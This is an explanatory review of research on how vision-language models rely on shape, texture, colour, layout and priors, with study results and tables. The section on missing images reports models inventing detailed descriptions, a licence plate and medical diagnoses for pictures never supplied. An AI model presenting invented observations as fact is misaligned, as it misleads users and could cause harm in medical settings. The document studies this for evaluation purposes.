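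The same doubt applies to good results. The letters in Wick's displays are evenly drawn on a white background, so a model that finds a T among 32 letters may still miss a small road sign in front of a busy shopfront.

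## Experiments that separate shape, texture, colour and layout

A photograph of a cat contains a cat's outline, fur, colouring and often a sofa, and any of these might be enough for a model to answer "cat". To find out which ones a model relies on, researchers edit pictures so that two properties point to different answers, or strip a picture down to a single property. Drawn test images don't show this, because they only test whether a model can report a property when a question asks for it.

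### A cat with elephant skin

Robert Geirhos and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2019. They used style transfer to repaint one photograph with the surface pattern of another. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) describes some of the resulting images: a cat with the cracked grey skin of an elephant, a bear made of aluminium cans and an aeroplane full of clock faces. Each picture is a cue conflict, because its shape belongs to one category (cat) and its texture to another (elephant). People named the shape almost every time, but four image classifiers, programs that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of categories, tended to name the texture.

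The standard set has 1,280 such pictures from 16 categories, including cat, bear, clock and bicycle. Researchers leave out the 80 in which shape and texture belong to the same category, and sum up the answers to the rest in one number:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a model names the shape in 60 out of 100 pictures, the texture in 20 and something else in the other 20. Its shape bias is 60/80 = 75%. A second model that names the shape in 6 pictures, the texture in 2 and something else in 92 also has a shape bias of 6/8 = 75%, although it recognises almost nothing. A useful report therefore also gives accuracy, here the share of pictures where the model named either the shape or the texture. That is 80% for the first model and 8% for the second. Shape bias can also rise when a model gets no better at shapes. If the first model still named 60 shapes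 but only 5 textures, its shape bias would rise to 60/65 = 92%.

### How VLMs resolve the conflict

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) ran the test on a wide range of VLMs from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 and many open models. In one version, the model picked from a list of all 16 category names. In the other, it wrote a short caption, which software matched to the closest category.

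On the multiple-choice version, the models' shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8% and averaged 61.6%. Captions gave a similar 63.9%. Both averages fall between the 96% that people score on the same pictures and the 22% that ResNet-50 scores after training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy averaged 78.9% on multiple choice and 71.0% on captions, so these ratios are based on many recognised pictures. Captions were less accurate partly because many were too general to name any of the categories.

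Much of the difference from ResNet-50 seems to come from the vision encoder. Many of the tested VLMs use CLIP, which was trained to match images with their captions and has a shape bias of about 60% without a language model attached. The VLMs' shape bias still differed from that of their encoders alone, ranging from 9.5 points lower to 7.4 points higher.

Gavrikov and colleagues then looked at how three of the models spread their confidence over the 16 options. Nearly all of it went to one option, rather than being split between cat and elephant. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the second choice was usually neither the shape nor the texture, and the top two options included both in only 17.7% of cases. They conclude that the encoder passes on both cues and that the language model then drops one of them.

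If both shape and texture information reach the language model, a prompt might shift its answers towards the cue it uses less. Asking for the shape changed little, since most models already favoured shape, while asking for the texture had a larger effect. The team also had another language model write prompts and revise them repeatedly based on their scores. These prompts could lower the shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 to 49% or raise it to 72% with little change in accuracy. The search used the test pictures themselves, so this range is the best case for one model. People also find it hard to ignore shape on request. In the 2019 study, those asked to name the texture still had a shape bias of about 70%.

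Measured shape bias therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, though even the largest shift from prompting left InternVL-Chat 1.1 with a much weaker shape bias than people have. Training can also change the bias.

### Problems with the stylised pictures

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that style transfer doesn't cleanly separate shape from texture, although the cue-conflict test assumes it does. They compared how well ImageNet classifiers recognised each category in the stylised pictures and in two kinds of pure shape picture, silhouettes and line drawings. If stylised shape were a fair stand-in for real shape, categories that were easy in the pure shape pictures should also have been easy in the stylised ones. Across categories, accuracy on the stylised shapes correlated with accuracy on the line drawings but not with accuracy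 on the silhouettes. Accuracy on the stylised textures also correlated with accuracy on the pure shape pictures, which suggests that the "texture" cue contains some shape.

Some of the pictures also make one cue much easier to recognise than the other. In one, a keyboard covered in elephant skin no longer looks like a keyboard. A model that answers "elephant" may have no preference for texture, because texture is the only recognisable cue left.

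Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name the shapes and textures in the standard pictures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement was 0.73 for shapes and only 0.29 for textures. If people often can't tell what a texture is, they will name the shape more often, so the 96% may reflect hard-to-recognise textures as well as a preference for shape.

The measured shape bias also depends on the list of permitted answers. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 categories, and for a given picture it might rank "rabbit" first and "cat" second. If the scorer allows only the 16 test categories, "cat" is scored instead, as a shape answer. With all categories allowed, convolutional networks (an older type of classifier that includes ResNet-50) gave the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21%. With the short list, they gave the shape 20% of the time and the texture 30%. By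 the formula above, the change of list alone raises the shape bias from 16% to 40%.

Gavrikov and colleagues gave their VLMs the same 16 names to choose from, so their multiple-choice figures have this weakness. The average shape bias was almost the same when the models wrote captions without seeing a list, which is somewhat reassuring, but the software still assigned each caption to one of the 16 categories.

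Kim and colleagues propose a replacement test with 6,000 pictures. People know ten of its categories by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten by texture, such as strawberries. It scores shape and texture separately, so a model that is bad at both can no longer look like one that is good at both. People's agreement on the new pictures was 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures.

### Recognising an object by its outline

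A model can favour shape over texture and still be bad at recognising shapes. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (PLOS ONE, 2026) illustrates this with 120,000 pictures, made from 3D models, in which each object has the texture of another. Some versions include shading and shadows, which convey depth, and others show only the outer contour.

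The PLOS ONE study found that, with only the contour, five top-performing networks classified the object by its shape in 35% of trials and by its texture in 27%. That gives a shape bias of about 56%, within the range of the VLMs above, but the networks gave neither answer in almost 40% of trials. People named the shape correctly in 87% of trials. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers told people to name the shape or the texture, but took the networks' answers from the probability each network gave each category. Even so, people recognised more objects by shape alone than the networks did by shape and texture together.

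A larger study reached a similar result in September 2026. Voss (2026) reports in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* that Biyu J. He's team at New York University independently altered the overall shape, internal parts and texture of pictures, then tested people and more than 200 deep neural networks on them. The pictures showed objects such as cats, butterflies, cars and corn on the cob. When only the overall shape was useful, every type of network did worse than people. The networks classified some cats as "crossword puzzles", according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026).

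Voss doesn't say whether any of the networks were VLMs. "Crossword puzzle" is one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so at least some of them were probably ordinary image classifiers. Comparing existing networks also can't establish Voss's claim that the gap is structural, meaning that more data or larger networks won't close it, because many of these networks learned from similar photographs. The main explanation Voss reports is about training. Photographs nearly always pair an object with its usual texture, so a network has little reason to learn the outline.

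By contrast, 34 of the 45 systems tested in *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) recognised silhouettes more accurately than people, who were right 71.9% of the time. The systems were 30 VLMs, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 15 image encoders without a language model. The test used 80 solid black silhouettes from the 2019 study and the recorded answers of its ten human observers. The encoders had an advantage because the team first used other silhouettes to work out how each one represented each category. The VLMs received only the picture and a list of 16 category names.

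With 80 pictures, each score has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so many of these leads over people could be due to chance, but the best VLMs are clearly ahead. The silhouettes have been public for years, so newer models may have seen some of them in training.

Athreya and Malladi also checked whether the models made mistakes on the same silhouettes as people. Two observers who are each right 71.9% of the time, but whose mistakes are unrelated, will still both be right or both be wrong on about 60% of pictures. The measure they used, called error consistency, corrects for this:

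κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 0 means two observers make unrelated mistakes, and a κ of 1 means they always fail on the same pictures. Pairs of people averaged 0.489.

| System | Silhouettes recognised (%) | Error consistency with people (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9 | 0.489 (between two people) |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 85.1 | 0.493 |
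| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8 | 0.372 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5 | 0.319 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.3 | 0.436 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7 | 0.389 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2 | 0.510 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 70.0 | 0.452 |

Of the 34 systems that beat people, 30 had a lower κ with people than two people have with each other. Claude Sonnet 5 recognised more silhouettes than Claude Opus 4.6, but the ones it missed were quite different from the ones people missed. It may use details of the edge that people don't notice, although the test can't show this. Such a model may therefore fail on a silhouette that looks easy to a person.

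The results probably differ from those of the New York study because the VLMs chose from 16 names, were trained on far more data than an ImageNet classifier, and were tested on silhouettes that people found fairly hard. The studies suggest that classifiers rely too little on outlines, and that VLMs of 2025 and 2026 can name a common object from a filled silhouette about as well as people or better.

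### When colour helps and when it misleads

Colour is harder to put in conflict with shape because most objects come in several colours, so researchers often remove or change it instead. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 32 VLMs on *ColorBench*, a set of ten tasks that depend on colour, such as naming an object's colour, counting the objects of one colour and finding a camouflaged animal. All the models were open except GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash.

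The team then turned every picture grey and asked the same questions again. Accuracy fell on most tasks, so the models had been using colour. But most models did better in grey on camouflage and colour illusions, where colour can mislead. A green insect on a leaf is hard to find by colour, but in grey it may still differ from the leaf in brightness or pattern. In a colour illusion, the surrounding colours make one patch seem to differ from another.

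On two other tasks, counting the colours in a picture and reading a character in coloured dots, about half of the models did better when the images were grey and half did worse. Liang and colleagues suggest that some models found another way to reach the answer. But many models scored so low on these tasks that they may have been guessing both with and without colour. With three to six options per question, guessing would score between 17% and 33% on average.

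People beat every model on every task they took, but the margins varied widely. They named colours correctly 92.0% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the best model, Gemini 2 Flash with step-by-step reasoning. For counting objects of a given colour, people scored 81.3% and the best model 50.5%. Estimating how much of a picture a colour covered was hard for people too: they scored 59.6% and the best model 58.0%. People scored 94.0% at reading characters in dots, while GPT-4o scored 58.6%, or 66.8% with step-by-step reasoning. Models scored far lower on HueManity's similar pictures, but there they had to write the characters themselves.

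A separate part of ColorBench uses questions whose answers don't depend on colour. It includes nine altered copies of each picture, made by shifting the colours of the whole picture, the object in question or the largest unrelated area. A model passes only if it answers correctly on the original and all nine copies. GPT-4o passed on 46.2% of the pictures, Gemini 2 Flash on 70.7% and the open model InternVL2.5-78B on 86.2%. Because a model must get all ten versions right, GPT-4o's 46.2% would correspond to about 93% accuracy on each version if its mistakes fell at random. A wrong answer on the original also counts as a failure, so the pass rate reflects ordinary mistakes as well as sensitivity to colour.

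Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 46.2% to 69.9%, although only the colours had changed. Reasoning may have kept the model focused on the question, or it may have made its answers more accurate overall.

### Naming and comparing colours

In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues showed six open models, of about 7 to 9 billion parameters, plain squares of a single colour with no objects. On 111 typical colours, such as a strong red or a clear yellow, the models agreed with people's names between 83% and 100% of the time. On a larger set of 330 colours, which included pale, dull and in-between ones, agreement dropped to between 64% and 83%. The reference answers for the larger set came from mathematical models that only approximate how people name colours.

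The team then asked "What would you call this color?" 100 times for each of 957 colours. Across all models, 21 shared terms made up 67.7% of the answers. GLM4.1V called many different blues just "blue", while Qwen2.5 also used "light blue" and "dark blue". Qwen2.5's finer vocabulary was less consistent. GLM4.1V had 24 colour names that it gave all 100 times for at least one colour, and Qwen2.5 had only two. Some of this variation comes from the randomness in how the models choose words by default.

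You can't judge how well a model tells colours apart from the names it gives them, because a person who calls two shades "blue" may still see that they differ. Athreya and Malladi showed each model three coloured marks and asked which was least like the other two, taking the right answers from similarity ratings by 20 people. A model that always chose the same position would score 35%. GPT-5.4-Pro scored 76.7%, GPT-5.5 73.5%, Claude Sonnet 5 70.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 53.3%. Claude Opus 4.7, at 35.0%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 31.9%, did no better than always choosing the same position.

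In another of their tasks, models counted the colours in a scatterplot. GPT-5.4-Pro was right in 75% of 40 plots and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in none. Counting also requires finding and keeping track of every group of points, so a wrong count may not mean that two colours looked the same to the model. The results for the two Claude Opus models show that a stronger model isn't necessarily better at comparing colours.

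### Recognising things from sparse cues

People can recognise a Dalmatian in a few black blotches. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 VLMs on similar pictures, which people understand only by combining scattered parts into a whole. The benchmark has 2,813 of these pictures in 12 groups, plus 800 ordinary animal photographs for comparison. The prompt described how the picture worked, named the kind of thing to look for and asked for a detailed description. A reply counted as correct only if it contained the full answer.

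The models averaged 18.7% across the 12 groups, compared with 78.4% on the ordinary photographs. Seven people averaged 66.4% on a sample of the pictures. The table shows results for some of the groups.

| What the model had to recognise | Range of the 11 VLMs (%) | Best model | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal in an ordinary photograph | 74.4–81.4 | GLM-5V-Turbo | not tested |
| Animal in sparse black and white patches | 53.6–88.2 | GLM-5V-Turbo | 71.4 |
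| Animal drawn in text symbols | 0–47.4 | GPT-4o | 68.6 |
| Figure in coloured dots | 3.4–46.6 | GPT-5.1 | 65.7 |
| Chinese text with strokes missing | 0–78.1 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 62.9 |
| Word formed by a scene | 1.3–8.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.9 |
| Animal formed by a scene | 0.7–5.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 |
| Person in an abstract portrait | 0–7.9 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.1 |

Scores differed a lot between the groups, which the average doesn't show. On the black and white patches, every model scored above 50% and several did better than people. The software made these pictures by raising the contrast of animal photographs and deleting parts of what remained, which kept the outline but removed most of the fur and colour. These scores are further evidence that VLMs can use shape without texture.

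Six models did better on the patches than on the ordinary photographs, but this doesn't mean that removing detail helps. Pu and colleagues kept only 306 of the 800 patch pictures, discarding those that people couldn't recognise or that had come out badly, so the remaining ones are easier than average. The scores on ordinary photographs may also be too low. All 11 models, old and new, scored between 74% and 81%, which could happen if some of the labels or accepted names were wrong.

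When the same software drew the animals in text symbols, most models failed. To see such an animal, a viewer has to ignore the individual symbols and notice where they are dense or sparse. GPT-4o identified 47% of the animals, but GLM-5V-Turbo, the best model on the patches, identified none. It described a cow made of symbols as a person with shoulder-length hair.

Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.5 identified 0.9% of the symbol animals, far fewer than the older GPT-4o. The 1,024-token limit on each reply may account for some of the drop. If hidden reasoning counted towards that limit, a model may have run out of tokens before naming the animal.

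When Pu and colleagues gave the models mirror-image text, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 read all 107 English sentences and none of the 107 Chinese phrases. Both sets were flipped in the same way, so the difference must come from the models' familiarity with the two scripts. Several of the 12 groups consist of Chinese word puzzles, so the 18.7% average depends partly on reading Chinese and is a poor measure of any one visual skill.

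People had some advantages too. The team removed pictures that people couldn't recognise, but not pictures that models couldn't recognise. Each person answered only five questions per group, so the human figures for single groups are rough. To make the comparison fairer, the team gave three of the models the same 60 questions as two of the people. The people scored 66.7%, and the models scored between 18.3% and 30.0%.

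### A scene that forms a shape

The models did worst on pictures in which a scene forms a larger figure. In one, white ornaments on a park bench under cherry trees spell "Faith". GPT-4o read the word, while GLM-5V-Turbo described seven ornate objects on a pink bench. In the pictures with hidden animals, the models' descriptions matched the style of the scene more than 90% of the time, yet no model identified more than 5% of the animals. The prompt included a hint that the parts also formed something larger and a suggestion to look as if from a distance.

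In these pictures, the scene is in the fine detail and the hidden figure is in the coarse pattern, which is what remains after blurring. Gavrikov and colleagues tested this kind of conflict with ordinary objects. They made 1,200 pictures, each combining the coarse pattern of one photograph with the edges and fine texture of another. When LLaVA-NeXT 7B recognised one of the two objects, it named the coarse one 52.4% of the time. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, the figure was 34.5%. Prompts designed to change these figures moved them by only a few percentage points.

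Some VLMs therefore favour fine detail over the general layout, which may contribute to their trouble with hidden figures. A picture containing only coarse colour and layout would be a different test, because it has no sharp image competing with the coarse pattern. Wick's blurred letters came closer to that, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 still found the T among them. This suggests that the models can use a coarse pattern when it is all they have, but miss it when a clear scene offers an easier answer.

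### Refusals that look like failures

Another possible cause of the low scores on abstract portraits is that models refuse to name real people for privacy reasons, even when they could recognise the face. GestaltBench uses 328 stylised portraits of public figures and counts any reply without the right name as a failure. Pu and colleagues don't count refusals separately. The models described the portraits' visible features fairly well by the team's own measure, but four of them, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, named nobody correctly, which could be due to either inability or policy.

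Models also refuse when there is no person to identify. In the cue-conflict test, GPT-4V refused to answer for 131 of the 1,280 pictures (roughly 10%), while the other models refused fewer than 1%. These refusals lowered its accuracy but not its shape bias, because the formula for shape bias counts only answers that name the shape or the texture.

Athreya and Malladi instead left out all unusable answers, most of which they attribute to content-moderation refusals. GPT-5.4-Pro gave no usable answer for 6 of the 80 silhouettes. Counting those as mistakes would have lowered its score from 85.1% to 78.8%, below Claude Sonnet 5's. Reporting refusals separately would let readers distinguish them from recognition errors. For portraits, researchers can avoid names by asking whether two pictures show the same person, as some have done with famous and unknown faces.

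## Tests that remove, degrade or falsify the image

Some experiments test whether a model relies on the image at all. Researchers ask a question about an image, then ask it again after withholding the image, blurring it, or altering it so that the correct answer changes. If the model's answer stays the same, it did not depend on what they removed or changed. It may instead reflect the language prior, which is the answer the model would give from the question and its general knowledge alone.

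### Answering without the image

In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues tested four frontier models from 2025 on six well-known sets of questions about images and videos. They then asked the same questions without the images or videos and without mentioning that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy.

That ratio doesn't account for correct guesses. One of the six sets consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, where random guessing scores 50%. A model that scores 70% with the scans could keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing without them. The scores themselves are more informative, and the paper gives enough figures to calculate them for three of the models on three of the sets. MMMU-Pro covers 30 university subjects, MedXpertQA-MM is a medical exam, and MicroVQA is about microscope images. The last column covers only the questions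 that none of the three models answered correctly without the image.

| Question set | Model | With image (%) | Without image (%) | With image, remaining questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 67.1 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 68.2 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 41.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 39.1 |
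| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 52.3 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 15.4 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 22.1 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 23.2 |

MicroVQA questions have five options, so guessing would score 20%. GPT-5.1 scored 44% without the microscope images, and adding them raised its score by only 18 points, to 62%. Asadi and colleagues report that for every model and question set, the accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. The figures in the table are consistent with this for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on MedXpertQA-MM without images and gained 40 points from them. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest score without images and the highest score with them on all three sets, so it depended on the images more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

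The paper proposes comparing models only on the remaining questions, which make up about a quarter of each set. This overcorrects. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), and the procedure would discard those even if the text held no clues. It also keeps the questions where the obvious guess is wrong. The paper warns against reading the new scores as absolute. Still, the scores on the remaining MicroVQA questions are close to the 20% expected from guessing, so the images helped very little there.

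Much of the accuracy without images seems to come from the way people write exam questions. To test this, the team trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions from the same set, it beat all the frontier models and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. Neither the radiologists nor the frontier models had practised on 100,000 questions in the same style, so the result is better evidence about the question set than about anyone's ability to read an X-ray.

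Screening out such questions is difficult. MMMU-Pro was filtered to remove questions that text-only models could answer, yet GPT-5.1 got 48% right without images. Researchers often screen by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, its accuracy was lower on all three sets than when it was not told, and on MMMU-Pro it did worse in 23 subjects and better in 5. This kind of screening therefore lets through questions that a model can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model picks up more clues from a question when it proceeds as if the image were there, though they did not look inside the model to check. Memorization may also contribute, since naming the question set in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images.

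Questions about mathematics and science are especially open to being answered without the image. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev and Gromova (2026) compared three models' answers with and without images on MMStar, a benchmark of questions chosen to require the image. The image didn't improve accuracy on 20.2% of the questions. These questions were overrepresented mainly in mathematics and science, and not in coarse perception. Zero gain doesn't prove that a model answered from the text, because a question that every model gets wrong both with and without the image also shows no gain. Degtiarev and Gromova note that settling the cause would require checking the questions one by one.

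### Descriptions of pictures that nobody supplied

Asadi and colleagues tested whether models report a missing image by sending them questions such as "What is the license plate number shown?" with no image attached. They wrote 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants all answered as if they could see a picture more than 60% of the time on average. The team used GPT-5 to classify the replies, and counted a reply as answering this way if it neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty.

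Some replies were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the licence plate as a Texas plate reading "BYR 3342" and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, both in textbook detail. GPT-5 also wrote a full report on a chest X-ray and reported nothing abnormal.

The prompt had a large effect. With a common instruction to base all statements on the visual evidence, most of the models described a nonexistent image 90% to 100% of the time. The companies' chat apps detected the missing image more often than their developer interfaces did, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed most of that advantage.

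Using a similar prompt, the team asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, again with nothing attached. Normal findings and refusals were among the most common results, but diagnoses of disease, often heart attack, melanoma or carcinoma, outnumbered them overall. Because the prompt falsely stated that an image was attached, the experiment shows what could happen when an upload fails unnoticed.

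These replies don't show that the models ignore pictures they do receive, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim this. In training, a question about a photograph nearly always comes with the photograph, so a model has little chance to learn to check whether it is there.

### Blurring the image step by step

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three small open models on twelve question sets with the images blurred to increasing degrees. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels in a window around it, and a wider window gives a stronger blur. The windows were 1 (no change), 3, 5, 7, 11, 15, 31 and 61 pixels wide. At 61 pixels, the outlines of objects disappear.

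The study measures agreement with the original answer in two ways. Single-level agreement is the share of answers at one level of blur that match the answer on the sharp picture. Consecutive agreement is the share that match at every level up to that one. If a model answers A, A, A, C, C, A, C, A over eight levels, from the sharp picture to the strongest blur, the last answer counts towards single-level agreement but not consecutive agreement, because the answer changed in between. On a yes-or-no question, random answers would match the original at the strongest blur half the time, but at all seven blurred levels only once in 128 tries.

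The table gives the results. The first three columns pool 42,078 questions, while the last two are averages over the twelve question sets.

| Model | Accuracy, sharp picture (%) | Accuracy, strongest blur (%) | Accuracy, no picture (%) | Single-level agreement, strongest blur (%) | Consecutive agreement, strongest blur (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 65.0 | 37.2 | 34.8 | 49.2 | 32.2 |
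| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 68.1 | 34.1 | 37.8 | 45.2 | 28.7 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 7B | 54.7 | 34.8 | 34.2 | 57.6 | 48.1 |

At the strongest blur, accuracy was about the same as with no picture, so the picture was contributing almost nothing. Yet 29% to 48% of the answers never changed as the blur increased. LLaVA changed its answers least and had the lowest accuracy on sharp pictures, which suggests that its answers were stable because it used the pictures less.

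Zhou and colleagues stress that the unchanged answers were about as accurate as the models' answers on sharp pictures. But an answer that never changes is exactly as right or wrong as it was on the sharp picture, so blur cannot lower its accuracy. Their main example is RePOPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. Overall accuracy dropped from 92.7% to 56.8%, about half of the answers never changed, and those were right 93.3% of the time. A model that read every sharp photograph well and, reasonably, answered "no" once it could see nothing would produce similar figures, as long as slightly more than half of the correct answers were "no".

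An unchanged answer can also be correct because the blurred picture still holds enough information, as Wick's blurred letters did. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues covered up to three quarters of each picture with grey squares. Between 48% and 65% of answers stayed the same throughout, and these were more accurate than the models' answers overall, as one would expect if the uncovered parts were often sufficient. Zhou and colleagues accept that a stable answer may be justified.

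Individual replies are sometimes clearer evidence. When asked what some cows were eating, Qwen2.5-VL 7B answered hay at every level of blur, although the correct answer was grains. As the blur increased, its explanation shifted from what was visible to what cows usually eat. When asked to subtract two numbers in another picture, it misread them differently as the blur increased but kept giving the correct difference.

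If a model gives the same answer after only the part of the image containing that answer is blurred, it is much harder to argue that the model read the answer from the image. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tests eight VLMs on 250 figures from scientific papers, and its tests include selective blurring and misleading captions.

### Matching parts of a damaged picture

In all these tests, the wording of the question can still give away the answer. *VisRes Bench* (Malagurski Törtei, Dahou and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using pictures as the answer options. A white tile of 80 by 80 pixels hides part of a photograph, and the model chooses which of four patches belongs there. The three wrong patches come from the same photograph and are the ones a separate vision model rated most similar to the right one. Some versions first blur or rotate the photograph or alter its brightness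 or edges. Two others cover 50% or 80% of a street scene with squares, and the model chooses the matching complete scene from four options.

| Version | GPT-5 (%) | Gemini 2.5 (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, no alteration | 23.7 | 26.0 | 94.1 |
| Patch, blur | 31.2 | 26.3 | 84.3 |
| Patch, altered edges | 27.2 | 25.0 | 82.6 |
| Patch, altered brightness | 25.3 | 27.4 | 85.6 |
| Patch, rotation | 35.4 | 34.4 | 92.0 |
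| Scene, 50% covered | 42.9 | 57.1 | 96.1 |
| Scene, 80% covered | 32.6 | 37.0 | 98.0 |

Guessing would score 25%. The two models' percentages are consistent with about 90 to 100 questions per version, which gives each score a margin of error of about 9 points, so most of the patch scores can't be told apart from guessing.

Malagurski Törtei and colleagues found that VLMs perform near chance under subtle changes to a picture, but the changes are not the cause, since both models were also at chance on unaltered photographs. They did poorly because the task requires comparing fine detail across several images, which the models in Berman and Deng's comparison task also failed to do. Degradation did have an effect on the covered scenes, where Gemini 2.5 scored 20 points lower when squares covered 80% of the scene than when they covered 50%, while people did equally well on both.

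In another part of the test, the model has to work out a rule to complete a three-by-three grid of photographs. GPT-5 was right 96% of the time when the rule was that all the objects in a row have the same colour, so the picture-only format was not the obstacle.

### Animals with an extra leg

A VLM counted three stripes on the AllSpark Team's four-striped shoe, the number on a famous brand's shoes. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this kind of mistake systematically, using familiar things altered so that the correct count no longer matches common knowledge. The researchers used image generators to add a leg to 91 animals, giving birds three legs and mammals five, and to change the logos on cars and shoes. They discarded pictures in which the change was unclear. They used simple programs to draw flags with a star or stripe too many or too few,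 chess sets with a piece missing or replaced, and game boards with an extra or missing row or column.

Another group of pictures contains optical illusions, some in their classic form and some redrawn so that the usual answer is wrong. A further group contains grids invented for the study, where the number of dots or marks in each cell follows a pattern that one cell breaks.

The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The researchers tested five models from early 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and later added GPT-5.

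| Altered picture | Mean of the five models (%) | GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.12 | 4.76 |
| Car and shoe logos | 6.13 | 14.95 |
| Flags | 9.25 | 25.83 |
| Chess pieces | 26.25 | 84.72 |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.26 | 18.15 |
| Invented grids | 22.44 | 18.15 |
| Optical illusions | 50.87 | 48.48 |
| Mean | 17.05 | 30.72 |

The five models averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.70% of their answers were the familiar but wrong one. Their average accuracy falls to 11.4% without the illusions, which are yes-or-no questions on which guessing scores 50%.

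The same models scored 100% on the unaltered pictures. Vo and colleagues reasonably take this as proof that the models had learned the subjects, but it doesn't show that they could count, because a model could answer "four" for a dog without using the image of its legs. A wrong answer on an altered picture therefore has two possible causes. The model may be able to count the legs but still answer from the prior, or it may be unable to count them and fall back on the prior.

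The background experiment suggests that the errors come from both reliance on prior knowledge and miscounting. Removing or changing the background raised average accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% and reduced the share of familiar answers from 75.70% to 35.12%, so surroundings that identify the subject encouraged the familiar answer. But the share of other wrong answers also rose, from 7% to 27%, because the models often miscounted even when they didn't give the familiar answer.

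Hints gave a similar result. The researchers showed o4-mini two labelled examples, one animal with four legs and one with five, and told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of its answers that gave the animal's usual number of legs fell from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%. With the same hints, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%. This improvement may not reflect better counting either, because always answering "five" would be right for 75% of the animals.

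Milder prompts had little effect on accuracy. Telling the models to rely only on what was visible raised the average by 1.9 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.7. Writing the subject's name above the picture, such as the brand name above a logo, lowered it by 4.5 points.

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) found a smaller drop on a similar test, CounterCount, which pairs ordinary pictures with altered ones such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen VLMs, 14 of them open, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, and most of the wrong answers gave the usual count, such as two ears for the rabbit. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, so the altered pictures were not ambiguous.

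### When the prior is a sensible guess

Real dogs almost never have five legs, and a model that takes this into account will usually be right. Suppose one dog photograph in 100,000 shows a fifth leg, and a blurry picture is 1,000 times as likely if the dog has five legs as if it has four. By Bayes' rule, the odds of five legs are then about 1 to 100. The best answer is still four, because the apparent fifth leg is more likely to be a tail or a shadow.

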